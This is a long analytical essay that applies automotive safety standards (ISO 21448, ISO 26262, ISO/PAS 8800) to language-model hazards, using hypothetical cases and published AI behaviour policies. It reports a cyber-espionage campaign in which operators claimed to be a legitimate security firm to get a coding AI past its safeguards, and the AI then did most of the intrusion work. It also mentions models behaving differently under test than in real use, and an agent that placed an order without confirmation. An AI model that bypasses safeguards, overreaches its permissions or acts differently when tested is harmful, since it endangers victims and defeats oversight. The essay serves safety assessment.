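### Why the written policy is the best starting point

Under ISO 21448, the developer decides what functionality is nominal, which counts against treating the user's request as the specification. A driver who sets a speed on the cruise control is using the function, not specifying it, and a user's request to a model is likewise an input. If a developer adopted "do whatever the user asks" as its policy, the assessor would have to accept that as the specification, but only because the developer had chosen it.

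The risk specification has a different defect. It requires only that the product be safe, so every unacceptably dangerous answer would depart from it, and the specification itself could never be insufficient. Engineers also could not build a model from it, because they would still have to decide which answers are too risky. The risk criterion is more useful for judging a specification than as the specification itself.

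The assessor should therefore first compare the answer with the developer's written policy, then ask whether a model that follows this policy keeps the risk reasonable. Some developers publish documents that allow this comparison, although none of the three candidates describes these documents exactly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI calls it a "living document outlining intended model behavior", wording close to ISO's "intended functionality". The company issued the latest edition on 29 October 2026.

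OpenAI does not endorse the request specification. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition rests on faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI distinguishes from literal obedience. The model has to understand what OpenAI, application developers and users want and value, and use judgement when its understanding is incomplete. This could change the result in Case 2, where the user asked how to remove a guard but presumably also wanted the saw to be safe afterwards. A model that served that wish would have mentioned refitting the guard.

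Her request is still part of the specification, as its lowest layer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. An assessor therefore needs the application developer's instructions as well as the Model Spec. For example, a toolmaker might build a help service on the model and instruct it to end every answer about guards with a reminder. An answer without the reminder would depart from the specification in that service, even if it conformed in a general chat application.

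OpenAI's account of harm combines the policy specification with something like the risk specification. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A firm boundary works like a written prohibition. Accounting for consequences resembles the risk specification, but the phrase sets no level at which a consequence becomes unacceptable. It is foreseeable that someone will forget to refit a guard, but two careful assessors could disagree about whether the model accounted for this adequately by correctly explaining how to remove the guard and saying nothing more.

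OpenAI has used both broad and narrow rules on dangerous information. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* records that the first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024, contained the rule "Don't provide information hazards". An information hazard is true information that can lead to harm, so an assessor who took the rule literally could count almost any hazardous help as a departure from it. OpenAI's more recent policy on weapons is narrower. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI already had policies against helping users carry out violent acts, and the help in Case 4 would depart from these.

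In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also committed to giving people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. How to remove and refit a saw guard plausibly counts as such information. A model that refused to discuss guards could therefore depart from the specification as much as one that helped a violent user. The commitment did not cover every product that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so the assessor must also know which product gave the answer.

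Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document of its own, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as a written "constitution" of principles that guide the model's behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper about whether models adhere to such documents, quotes Anthropic as saying that it trained Claude to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" and to have traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness. Read literally, "harmless" is stricter than the risk specification, because it rules out even reasonable risks. Nobody could apply that reading to saws, since any explanation of how to use one may contribute to an injury. Like "account for foreseeable consequences", "harmless" needs a threshold before anyone can use it to decide Case 2.

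### How far testers can check these documents

Engineers can test a vehicle requirement such as "stop at the crosswalk" by driving up to a crosswalk. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The document is not formal in the engineering sense, because OpenAI wrote it in ordinary prose and much of it calls for interpretation.

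Some of OpenAI's Model Spec is fairly easy to test. *SpecEval* distinguishes its explicit safety constraints, such as avoiding extremist content, from more subjective traits, such as expressing empathy or "rational optimism". A tester can send a model many requests with a stated violent purpose and count how often it helps. OpenAI also published prompts for testing its models' adherence to the Model Spec with the February 2025 edition, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

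Other parts are promises about OpenAI's own conduct. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI wrote that it would not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation or undermining human autonomy. A tester cannot check that promise from a single answer, because it concerns what people do with many answers and how the company responds.

The parts of the specification that rely on the model's judgement are the hardest to test, and OpenAI relies on that judgement deliberately. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 edition, explains that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". This is sensible for a product that people use in unforeseen ways, and it means that behaviour is not permitted just because the document doesn't mention it. But testers then have no expected result to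 compare with the model's answer.

Examples can make up for some of this, as they show how the developer applies its principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new edition similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations favour the same response, and so do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An example in which a man says he wants to hurt someone would settle Case 4, but that case is already fairly clear. For Case 2, an assessor would want an example with an innocent question, a correct answer and an omitted precaution.

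A manufacturer verifies a car against its specification before selling it. By contrast, CNA reports that when OpenAI published the October edition, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the document. The document can still be treated as a specification rather than only an aspiration, because it states what the developer wants and ISO 21448 allows performance insufficiencies to be known. OpenAI's admission describes one in general terms. But the document is poor evidence of how the model will behave, so the assessor has to examine the answer itself.

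### Why a model has no operating domain

A vehicle function has a bounded task and a bounded set of operating conditions, called its operational design domain. A motorway assistant, for instance, may operate only on certain roads, below a certain speed and in certain weather. Tesla's rolling-stop function had seven such conditions. Even a bad specification of this kind is easy to examine, because the assessor can work from the list of conditions.

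OpenAI describes its general-purpose models by giving examples of their uses. According to the release notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra supports "a range of tasks, including visual reasoning, computer use, and writing". The word "including" leaves the range open. The October edition of the Model Spec calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", a choice OpenAI attributes to the broader range of uses.

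A motorway assistant must not operate outside its domain, so it should stay off on any road type missing from its specification. A general-purpose model answers by default, and if its policy consists only of prohibitions, it is allowed to help with any topic the policy omits. The developer of a motorway assistant can therefore leave out difficult roads and add them later, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to foresee each danger or trust the model to recognise it.

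Whether a model has a defined domain depends on the product, not on the underlying technology. The same Releasebot page lists an OpenAI classifier that scores images for potential child sexual abuse material. It has one kind of input and one kind of output, approved organisations use it, and trained reviewers make the decisions. An assessor could state its task in one sentence. GPT-6 Rosalind Research falls between this classifier and a general-purpose model. OpenAI offers it to approved customers for life-sciences research, with safeguards designed for biological work. That narrows the users and the subject, but a multistep research task can still take many forms.

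### AI as a component of a vehicle function

Recent guidance on AI in cars starts from a function that engineers have already specified. The main document is ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification that covers AI in the safety-related functions of road vehicles. It is not limited to automated driving or to particular machine-learning techniques, and it builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, a set of slides giving the personal views of Ramesh, an engineer at General Motors, reports that ISO released the specification in December 2024.

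In Ramesh's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 follows ISO 26262 for functional-safety risks and extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to the performance limitations of AI. Engineers analyse those limitations and derive safety requirements from them. The document also adds the concept of a "data set insufficiency". For example, a data set that lacks cyclists at night can leave a detector unable to recognise them. The document defines separate safety life cycles for the AI component and its data sets, which engineers integrate with the safety life cycle of the whole system.

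This helps an assessor whose model is part of a car. If a detector misses a cyclist, the vehicle's specification establishes that the car should have detected the cyclist, and the engineers can trace the failure to the component or its data. A chatbot has no function above the model from which to derive such a requirement, because the published behaviour specification is already the top level. ISO/PAS 8800 could help explain why the model in Case 1 gave a wrong dose, but in Case 2 the model performed well and the doubt is about the rule it followed.

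Ramesh reports that planning for the next version of ISO/PAS 8800 had begun and that it might cover systems based on language models. The slides leave open how much of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 would suit such systems. They list two possible approaches, which are to "hide behind the human" by making people fully responsible for what they do with the output, or to verify each output while the system runs. Verifying outputs would require a criterion for a good answer, so the difficulty with Case 2 would remain.

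### A method for finding a dangerous rule

ISO 21448 does not name a method for finding such rules, so *Risk Management Core*, by Nayel Fabian Salem and colleagues, proposes one. The method's first step is to look for danger in the behaviour the developer wants, before considering any deviation from it.

They call the set of specified behaviours T, for target behaviour, and the set of hazardous behaviours H. The overlap, T ∩ H, contains behaviour that is both specified and hazardous. The rest of the hazardous behaviour, H \ T, consists of deviations from the specification. The developer works in two rounds:

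1. The developer estimates the risk from T ∩ H. If it exceeds the acceptable level, the developer sets a safety goal and changes the specification, or takes another measure such as restricting the operating domain, and then repeats the analysis.
2. Once the specified behaviour is acceptable, the developer adds the risk from H \ T. The sum must stay below the acceptable level.

Salem and colleagues try this on an automated van approaching a city crosswalk. They derive a rule from the German traffic code that the van must stop if a pedestrian intends to use the crosswalk. The van infers this intention from the pedestrian's position near the crosswalk. The rule causes no danger as long as people cross there. But if someone crosses the road between the van and the crosswalk, the rule does not apply, so the van keeps going as specified and may hit the pedestrian.

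The example risk assessment assumes a fleet of 1,000 vans in Berlin, each operating for 22 hours a day and having three near misses with pedestrians at crosswalks a year. It also assumes that one near miss in 3,000 is fatal, which gives one death a year in about 8 million operating hours, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For human drivers, accident records show one pedestrian death at a Berlin crosswalk in six years, which gives 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ per driving hour. The imagined fleet is thus about 270 times as dangerous to pedestrians at crosswalks, so the specification has to change. The new version requires the van to infer a pedestrian's intention from the traffic situation as a whole. The analysis turns to deviations, such as failing to detect a pedestrian on the crosswalk, only after this change.

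Salem and colleagues make clear that the figures are assumptions and do not describe real vans. The specification in the example omits people who cross elsewhere, but the definition of T ∩ H applies equally to a complete rule that is dangerous, such as the half-second following distance.

An assessor could use the same steps for the saw. The target behaviour is to explain how to remove the guard when a user wants to clean the machine. In one scenario the user refits the guard afterwards, and in another she forgets and runs the saw without it. The target behaviour is the same in both. If the estimated risk is too high, the developer can add a reminder to refit the guard and analyse the behaviour again.

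This is harder to do for everything a general-purpose model may answer. The method requires a catalogue of scenarios, knowledge of the sources of danger and criteria for acceptable risk, and Salem and colleagues leave shortcomings in these inputs outside the scope of their paper. A crosswalk has a limited number of relevant scenarios, but the catalogue for a model without an operating domain has no natural end. An assessor can still work topic by topic, starting with subjects such as power tools or medicines, where accident records already show how people get hurt.

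### Rewriting the document

The policy specification is a text, so its author can change it. Suppose a developer's policy requires the model to refuse when a user states a violent purpose. The model helps anyway, as in Case 4, and the assessor records a departure. The developer then deletes the requirement without retraining the model or adding a filter. When the next user makes the same request, the model gives the same help and now conforms to the policy, although the victim is in as much danger as before.

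On the shortfall reading, deleting a refusal from the policy may work, because a developer that really no longer wants the refusal has not fallen short of its intention. If assessors counted only departures from the policy, a developer could improve its record by shortening the policy, and one with strict rules would look worse than one with none.

Under the contribution reading, deleting the rule does not remove the functional insufficiency. The hazardous help moves from H \ T to T ∩ H, so it stays in H. The assessor now records an insufficiency of specification instead of a performance insufficiency, and the developer still has to deal with it. The only difference for the developer is having to restore the rule before making the model follow it.

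Developers revise these documents often. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and again ten weeks later. Such changes can turn conforming answers into departures. According to Engadget, OpenAI decided to restrict practical information for teenagers about weapons and security systems that could facilitate violence, even when there is no sign of violent intent. An answer to a teenager's harmless question about a security system might have conformed to the old policy but would depart from the new one, even though the answer is no more dangerous than before.

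A developer can also have good reasons for removing a rule. When OpenAI updated the Model Spec in February 2025, it stressed the freedom to explore and debate with AI "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. A rule against explaining how to remove any safety device would prevent some injuries, but it would also keep people from learning how to clean a saw properly. Under the contribution reading, the developer may drop that rule but must still judge the risk that remains, because rewriting the policy does not replace that judgment.

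For the hazard analysis, the assessor should record which edition of the model's specification applied when the model gave its answer, along with any instructions from the application's developer. The assessor should judge an answer given on 1 October 2026 against OpenAI's August edition, even if the injury happened in November.

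## How the user's intention affects whether the harm is in scope

Suppose two people ask a model the same question about a dangerous subject and receive the same answer. One is a student who carelessly hurts himself, and the other deliberately injures a neighbour. ISO 21448 may cover only the first injury, even though the model and its specification were the same in both cases. Three of the standard's provisions bear on deliberate acts: the definition of misuse, the exclusion of "feature abuse" and the exclusion of cybersecurity threats.

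### What ISO counts as misuse

ISO divides misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend, into two kinds. Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour, which makes it a triggering condition or part of one. For example, a driver switches on a highway function in a town, and the car does not detect or react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse leaves the car's behaviour unchanged. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep at the wheel and a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt while the car is driving itself, which can make an injury worse.

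Both kinds of misuse are in scope if they are reasonably foreseeable. ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system. Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, similarly note that drivers may misuse a system because they misunderstand it. They propose testing misuse scenarios in a driving simulator, with the aim of giving drivers unambiguous information about what the system is doing. This helps drivers whose misuse comes from misunderstanding, but it does not stop someone who fully understands a model's answer and wants to use it to injure another person.

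The ISO 21448 definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations of the system or its use "with the intention to cause harm". Deliberate use can still be misuse if the user does not intend harm. For example, a driver may know that a function is for highways but switch it on in a town because he wants a rest from steering.

The definition of "misuse" excludes malicious use, but that alone does not put malicious use out of scope. A malicious user's request could still be a triggering condition, since ISO 21448 does not limit triggering conditions to misuse or innocent acts. Whether the harm is excluded therefore depends on the scope of the standard.

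### Feature abuse in 2019 and 2022

Both versions of ISO 21448 exclude feature abuse, but they describe it differently. ISO published the first version in January 2019 as a publicly available specification and withdrew it in 2022. Its abstract describes feature abuse as "intentional alteration to the system operation". The 2022 edition applies the term to deliberate actions that "clearly violate the system's intended use".

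The 2022 wording is wider. Under both versions, a driver commits feature abuse if he rewires his car so that it stops checking whether his hands are on the wheel. Only the 2022 wording clearly covers a driver who steers a car into a crowd without having altered it.

The difference in wording matters considerably for language models. Retraining a freely available model until it stops refusing alters the system, but typing a question does not. Neither Case 3 nor Case 4 would have been feature abuse under the 2019 wording, but Case 4 probably is under the 2022 wording.

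ISO does not mention this change in the foreword's list of main changes, and two notes in the 2022 edition still reflect the older idea. One is the note on misuse, which refers to deliberate alterations. The other, in the introduction, excludes only intentional alterations to the system's operation from reasonably foreseeable misuse. An assessor who relied on the introduction could conclude that ISO excludes only tampering.

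The wider wording also comes close to excluding one of ISO's own examples of misuse, in which a driver activates an automated system outside the conditions given in the user manual. A driver who has read the manual deliberately violates the intended use, yet ISO calls this direct misuse, which is in scope. Unless ISO had in mind only drivers who did not know the conditions, an ordinary breach of the manual must not violate the intended use "clearly" enough to count as abuse. ISO does not say how clear a violation has to be, or to whom it has to be clear.

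### Case 2 and harm from ordinary requests

None of the exclusions applies to Case 2. The user had an innocent reason for asking her question, and it was the kind of question a general-purpose model is meant to answer. She misused the saw by running it without its guard, but the saw is a separate product, and she did not misuse the model. Her colleague's injury is therefore still in scope, and the assessor still has to decide whether the explanation was hazardous.

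In *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied harm from ordinary requests of this sort. They use the term "secondary risk" for cases where the request is benign and the answer accomplishes the task but is still harmful. This differs from a jailbreak, in which a user uses a deceptive prompt to get past a model's safeguards, and from a hallucination, in which the model generates made-up information.

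Secondary risks take two forms. In an excessive response, the model adds something harmful to an already adequate answer. For instance, a model asked how to free up disk space gives correct advice, then recommends commands that could delete important files. In speculative advice, the model guesses at a wish the user never expressed. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked how to raise one's income recommends high-risk drug trials.

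The researchers assembled 650 benign requests in eight risk categories. A search program then rewrote requests over many rounds, keeping versions that produced more harmful answers but still read as natural requests for the same task. Three language models judged the answers, and three people checked the results by hand. The paper reports testing 16 models but names only 14.

For the nine text-only models, the automated judges found the following rates:

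| Requests | Excessive response | Speculative advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled at random | 13–26% | 11–24% |
| Optimised by the search program | 58–76% | 51–68% |

Claude 3.7 had the lowest rates and Gemma 2 the highest. The human checks gave similar figures. Harmful additions still appeared when answers were limited to 128 tokens (roughly a short paragraph), so long answers were not the only cause. Optimised requests also produced secondary risks in about half of the tests with models that could operate a computer, phone or website. When a user asked one such model to find a pair of Apple AirPods, it ordered them without confirmation.

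For Case 2, the study shows that an answer can do harm even when the request is innocent and the answer accomplishes the task, and that this happens with models from many developers. An assessor who looked only at malicious users and wrong answers would miss all of this harm.

The study by Chen and colleagues does not show how often accurate help leads to injury. It measured harmful additions, whereas the problem with the saw explanation was an omission. Its baseline is the minimal adequate answer, so an explanation without a reminder would count as faultless. It also counts biased statements, lost money and invaded privacy as harm, which ISO does not. The higher rates come from a deliberate search for bad cases. The random samples are a better guide to ordinary use, but they were also drawn from requests chosen for their risks. The tested models are several generations old.

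### What "clearly" means for Cases 3 and 4

In Case 4, the user wrote that he wanted to injure someone. If the developer's policy forbids such use, he clearly and deliberately violated the intended use. ISO's exclusion appears to apply, even though the model helped him after receiving his statement.

Case 3 is harder because the user hid his purpose. He used the answer deliberately, and no developer of an ordinary model intends its answers to injure people. Whether he *clearly* violated the intended use depends on who must be able to see the violation.

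On one reading, the violation only has to be clear once all the facts are known. A court that learned what the man had planned would readily call it abuse, so the harm is out of scope. On the other reading, the violation must be visible in the action itself. The man asked a question that students also ask, in the words they use, and nothing about that was clearly improper, so the harm stays in scope.

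ISO's wording supports the second reading, because it applies "clearly violate" to actions and has already dealt with the actor's state of mind by requiring the actions to be deliberate. The second reading also suits the purpose of a hazard analysis. Developers do most of a hazard analysis before anyone is hurt, when the assessor has no individual user to investigate, only a type of request that will come from a mixture of people. Excluding the whole type because some of those people will be malicious would also exclude the honest students who may hurt themselves.

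But a supporter of the first reading can answer that the assessor can analyse the request for honest users and exclude only the scenario in which a malicious user sends it, without removing the whole type. ISO's wording permits this. It is better to keep Case 3 in the analysis and record that its inclusion depends on how one reads "clearly".

### A state of mind the model cannot observe

Applying these exclusions to language models creates two difficulties that ISO does not discuss. Both are inferences from its wording.

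The same answer can be in or out of scope depending on what the user intended. On the broad reading of "clearly", the student's injury is in scope and the neighbour's is not, although no test of the model could tell the two conversations apart. To count the in-scope injuries its model contributes to, a developer would have to investigate what users intended. It would also have an interest in finding that users were malicious, since each such finding would remove an injury from the analysis.

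ISO already classifies some events by facts a car may not detect. A driver who falls asleep commits indirect misuse whether or not a monitoring system detects it. A malicious user's intention is different because a camera can in principle detect closed eyes, whereas a well-concealed purpose leaves nothing in the conversation to detect. The developer also has to address the sleeping driver, because he counts as foreseeable misuse, but may exclude the malicious user, who counts as an abuser.

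The study of secondary risks has the same problem. Chen and colleagues exclude malicious users by definition, but their program can only examine the text of a request and treats it as benign if it resembles natural, ordinary requests. The question in Case 3 would easily pass this test.

### A model that is meant to answer everything

The second difficulty is that abuse depends on the intended use, which the developer decides. If a developer adopts "do what the user asks" as its specification, no request can violate the intended use. The man in Case 4 used the product as its developer intended, so ISO's exclusion of feature abuse does not apply and his victim's injury is in scope. If a more careful developer forbids violent uses, the same injury is out of scope.

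This has some justification, because a company that sells a product for every purpose has less excuse for ignoring the harmful ones. But it also lets a developer shorten its hazard analysis simply by adding a sentence to the terms of use that forbids users to cause harm, even if none of the product's answers change.

The permissive developer might reply that its intended use never included crime, because every manufacturer takes that exclusion for granted. The exclusion then rests on a general rule that nobody wrote into the specification. Engineers at car companies may well understand it that way. But a language-model developer that relies on an unwritten rule cannot also insist that its specification consists only of what it wrote down.

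It helps the assessor to distinguish restrictions that affect the product from those that exist only on paper. A policy against violent use is evidence of what the developer intends if it governs how the model is trained to respond, but a ban that appears only in the terms of use is weak evidence of what the model is for.

### Why controllability does not work for a malicious user

Suppose the assessor keeps Case 3 in the analysis and tries to rate its risk. Under ISO 26262, the rating depends on the hazardous event's severity, the probability that people are exposed to the situation, and the event's controllability. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy of automated-driving terms, defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who may be the driver, passengers or people near the vehicle.

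Part 3 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) sorts controllability into four classes, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Between C1 and C3, each step represents a tenfold difference in probability. For the most severe injuries in a very common situation, the required level of safety effort rises from B for a C1 event to D, the highest level, for a C3 event.

To estimate the class, ISO assumes that the driver is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law, including the duty to avoid risks to others. It also accounts for foreseeable misuse, such as the common habit of following too closely. But even a driver who does this will brake when he sees the car ahead stop, because he doesn't want to crash.

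This method suits Case 2. Neither the user nor her colleague wants to lose a finger, so the assessor can estimate how often one of them will notice the missing guard in time. The method suits Case 3 less well because the person best placed to prevent the injury is trying to cause it.

The assessor could choose C3, because ISO recommends the higher class wherever there is reasonable doubt. For events that do not concern a vehicle's direction or speed, ISO also allows an estimate of whether the person at risk can escape or be rescued, and it notes that this person may be unaware of the danger. The estimate could therefore consider what the victim and bystanders can do, instead of what the driver can do.

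Rating every malicious case C3 is safer than guessing from how careful users behave, but it does not make the method suitable, because the rating then no longer distinguishes a threat the police can easily stop from one that nobody can. The exposure estimate is similarly weak because ISO bases it on a representative sample of situations, while a malicious user chooses his own, perhaps a time when the victim is alone. The last two probabilities in Putze and colleagues' chain, for the hazardous event and the harm, are no easier to estimate, because one person arranges both. Frequencies from ordinary use can't predict what he will do, especially if he tries again after each failure.

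### Whether a request can be a security attack

The assessor might want to pass Cases 3 and 4 to security engineers, who are used to adversaries who choose when to act. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448. Its overview of safety topics assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

A plain request does not fit that description well. In Case 4, the user typed what he wanted and the model provided it. If the developer had specified no refusal, he had no barrier to break. If it had specified one, the model failed to refuse, but he did nothing to make it fail. One could still call the failure a vulnerability because a malicious person benefited from it. But then any limitation useful to a criminal would be a security problem, and the boundary between the two standards would disappear.

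Deception can change this. If a model gives certain answers only to professionals and accepts the user's word that he is one, a false claim can reasonably be called an attack on an access control. But if the model would have given anyone the same answer, the lie made no difference. The assessor can check this by sending the request without the cover story. In Case 3 as described, an honest student would have received the same answer, so the concealment exploited no vulnerability.

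In one real case, the users hid their purpose and attacked the safeguards. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. A few of the break-ins succeeded.

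The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. This matches Case 3, in which the user conceals their purpose, and honest security professionals make similar requests every day. But the operators also took steps to get around Claude's safeguards, and that part of the incident was an ordinary security attack. An assessor would have to assign the circumvention to security and separately consider any help that Claude would have given a genuine tester.

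The campaign differs from Case 3 in two other respects. First, the reported harm was data theft, which is not harm in ISO's sense. Second, the model did far more than answer questions. Anthropic, the model's developer, estimated from its own investigation that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. If these figures are roughly right, the model performed most of the harmful acts itself, rather than producing text for a person to read and act on.

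ISO's overview table has a row for foreseeable misuse and a row for attacks on vulnerabilities, but none for deliberate abuse of a product that works normally, such as a malicious request that exploits no vulnerability. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that predates the final standard, interprets ISO 21448 as covering foreseeable misuse but excluding "antagonistic attacks", and for that reason does not discuss security. This is sensible for a pedestrian detector, because an attacker can do little with its normal operation. But with a general-purpose model, a safety assessor who leaves out all adversaries and a security assessor who looks only for vulnerabilities would both miss Case 4.

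### Who is responsible for deliberate harm

There is a good case for leaving deliberate harm out of a safety standard. A person who chooses to injure someone is responsible for the injury, and it would be unfair to treat the manufacturer of the tool as though it had caused an accident. Nobody asks a car maker to prevent a driver from deliberately ramming a pedestrian. A safety analysis that had to cover every way someone could deliberately cause harm with a car would never end, and the resulting restrictions would mostly burden people who had done nothing wrong. Safety analysis methods are also poorly suited to the task, as the trouble with controllability shows.

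The comparison with a driver who rams someone is weaker for a language model, because the model itself produces the hazardous help. The driver supplies the plan and the steering, and the car supplies the same motion as on any other journey, whereas a model composes an answer to a particular request. Its developer can foresee that some people will ask for help with violence, and can limit what they receive by training the model to refuse, filtering its output or restricting access. A car maker has no comparable way to tell whether a driver is steering to kill someone, at least until the last moment.

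More than one party can also be responsible for the same harm. A man who injures his neighbour is fully to blame for it, but the developer may still have neglected an easy precaution. The purpose of a hazard analysis is to find such precautions, not to assign blame.

Engineers have often relied on human operators to keep a machine within its intended limits, as when a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that for automated vehicles, enforcing those limits has to be part of safety itself. Their argument concerns operating conditions rather than crime, so it does not settle Case 4, but it counts against the idea that a developer has done enough by telling people what the product is not for.

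Anthropic treated the espionage campaign as partly its own responsibility. Over ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then expanded its detection of such activity and developed better classifiers, programs that flag suspicious use. Anthropic calls this preventing "misuse", using the word in the sense that ISO excludes. The company also cannot treat such users as unforeseeable, because an index of threat reports lists dozens more labels like GTG-1002 under a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026.

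These arguments show that a developer should deal with foreseeable malicious requests. They do not bring Case 4 within ISO 21448, because the standard excludes clear and deliberate abuse and makes no exception for abuse the developer could easily have prevented. ISO 26262 requires an organisation to use its own procedures to address any hazard that its hazard analysis identifies outside the standard's scope. An assessor who excludes Case 4 can take the same approach by recording the reason for the exclusion and naming the person who will deal with the hazard.

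## Judging whether accurate help is hazardous

The explanation of the saw guard in Case 2 may follow the developer's policy exactly, and none of ISO's exclusions covers the colleague's injury. The assessor still has to decide whether giving the explanation was hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 does not define that term, but its criterion of unreasonable risk could serve as a threshold.

### From unreasonable risk to a usable criterion

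Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on society's moral concepts, which engineers cannot measure, so ISO 21448 has developers set an acceptance criterion. The criterion can be a number, such as the maximum incidents per hour, or a principle, such as keeping the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

ISO gives two examples of how to set a criterion. Developers can use traffic statistics to derive a reasonable rate, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres. They can also compare the function's effect with one that drivers already control, as with the lane-keeping system and the gust of side wind.

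Both methods work for Case 2, at least with invented figures. Suppose workshop records show 2 hand injuries per 100,000 cleanings among people who follow the saw's printed manual, which tells them to refit the guard. If people who follow the model's explanation have 5 per 100,000, the explanation fails a criterion based on those records. The manual is also something people already tolerate, so it can be used for the second method. Workshops accept manuals that explain how to remove a guard, so explaining it cannot be unacceptable in itself, but the model's explanation omits the reminder to refit the guard.

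ALARP leads to the same result without injury figures, because it requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would take far more money or effort than it is worth. A sentence about refitting the guard takes almost no effort to add, so leaving it out fails ALARP even if injuries are rare. Case 3 is harder because refusing the man's question would mean refusing every honest student who asks it, and the assessor has to weigh the loss to those students against the injuries a refusal would prevent.

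The developer also needs a validation target to show that the model meets the criterion. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The equivalent for a model would be a long series of test requests in which it never omits the reminder. If a tester sends *n* independent requests and finds no omissions, they can be 95% confident that the true omission rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 answers without an omission would support a claim of fewer than one omission in 1,000.

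That inference depends on the model treating test requests like real ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

### Who would set the criterion for a model

Under ISO 21448, developers specify the acceptance criteria, although the standard defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's judgement. For cars, outsiders can check the developer's figure against accident records. The standard's bibliography lists accident databases covering Britain, Germany, the United States and Europe as a whole.

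Injuries that follow a chatbot's answer are much harder to count, because the developer may have the conversation but seldom learns of the injury, and the hospital that treats the injury doesn't see the conversation. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on prevalence and severity remain limited even for well-documented criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and blackmail.

Developers mostly set their own limits for now. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025. Most risk-management initiatives are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to require some practices by law.

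A developer knows its model best but has a commercial reason to choose a lenient criterion. It would be better for the developer to propose the criterion and for a regulator to approve it before testing begins, so that the developer cannot adjust it to fit the results.

### A hazard that grows with capability

Suppose the assessor concludes that answers like the one in Case 3 create an unreasonable risk. The usual entry when AI contributes to an accident is a performance insufficiency, but that term means a limitation of technical capability. For example, when a car's detector misses obstacles because its range is too short, a longer range makes the car safer.

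In Case 3, more capability makes the outcome worse. The model gave the man an answer that worked, whereas a weaker model would have given him a vague or mistaken one, and his plan might have failed. Because the injury followed from the model's capability, there is no obvious limitation to record.

The same improvement can therefore reduce one hazard and increase another. A model that knows more about medicines will give fewer wrong doses to people like the user in Case 1, but it will also be more useful to a poisoner. If an assessor recorded both hazards as performance insufficiencies, engineers would try to fix both by improving the model's knowledge, which would make the poisoning hazard worse.

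A defender of the category can reply that a model also needs to recognise when it should not carry out a task, and that failing to recognise a dangerous request is itself a limitation of capability. This reply is strong because a model that cannot distinguish a threat from a joke seems to have a performance insufficiency, just as perception software does when it cannot distinguish a road sign from a vehicle.

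The reply covers Case 4 if the developer specified a refusal, because the user stated his purpose and the model failed to act on it. It also covers a variant of Case 3 in which the man mentioned a quarrel with his neighbour earlier in the conversation and a more perceptive model would have made the connection. It may cover Case 2 as well, if a better model would have foreseen that people forget to refit guards. In each of these, the assessor should record the model's failure to recognise the danger, not the accuracy of its answer. A filter that screens requests may fail in the same way.

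The reply does not help with Case 3 as originally described, because nothing in the conversation distinguished the man from a student. Even a model that interpreted every word correctly would have had no basis for treating him differently. The reply also does not help when the developer has decided that the model should answer dangerous questions. Such a model may correctly identify a question as dangerous and still answer it, as specified, so any insufficiency lies in the specification.

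### Uplift and the choice of baseline

If a hazard grows with capability, the assessor needs to know how much the model adds to what people could already do. AI developers and researchers call this uplift. It depends on the baseline, which is what the person would have used without the model.

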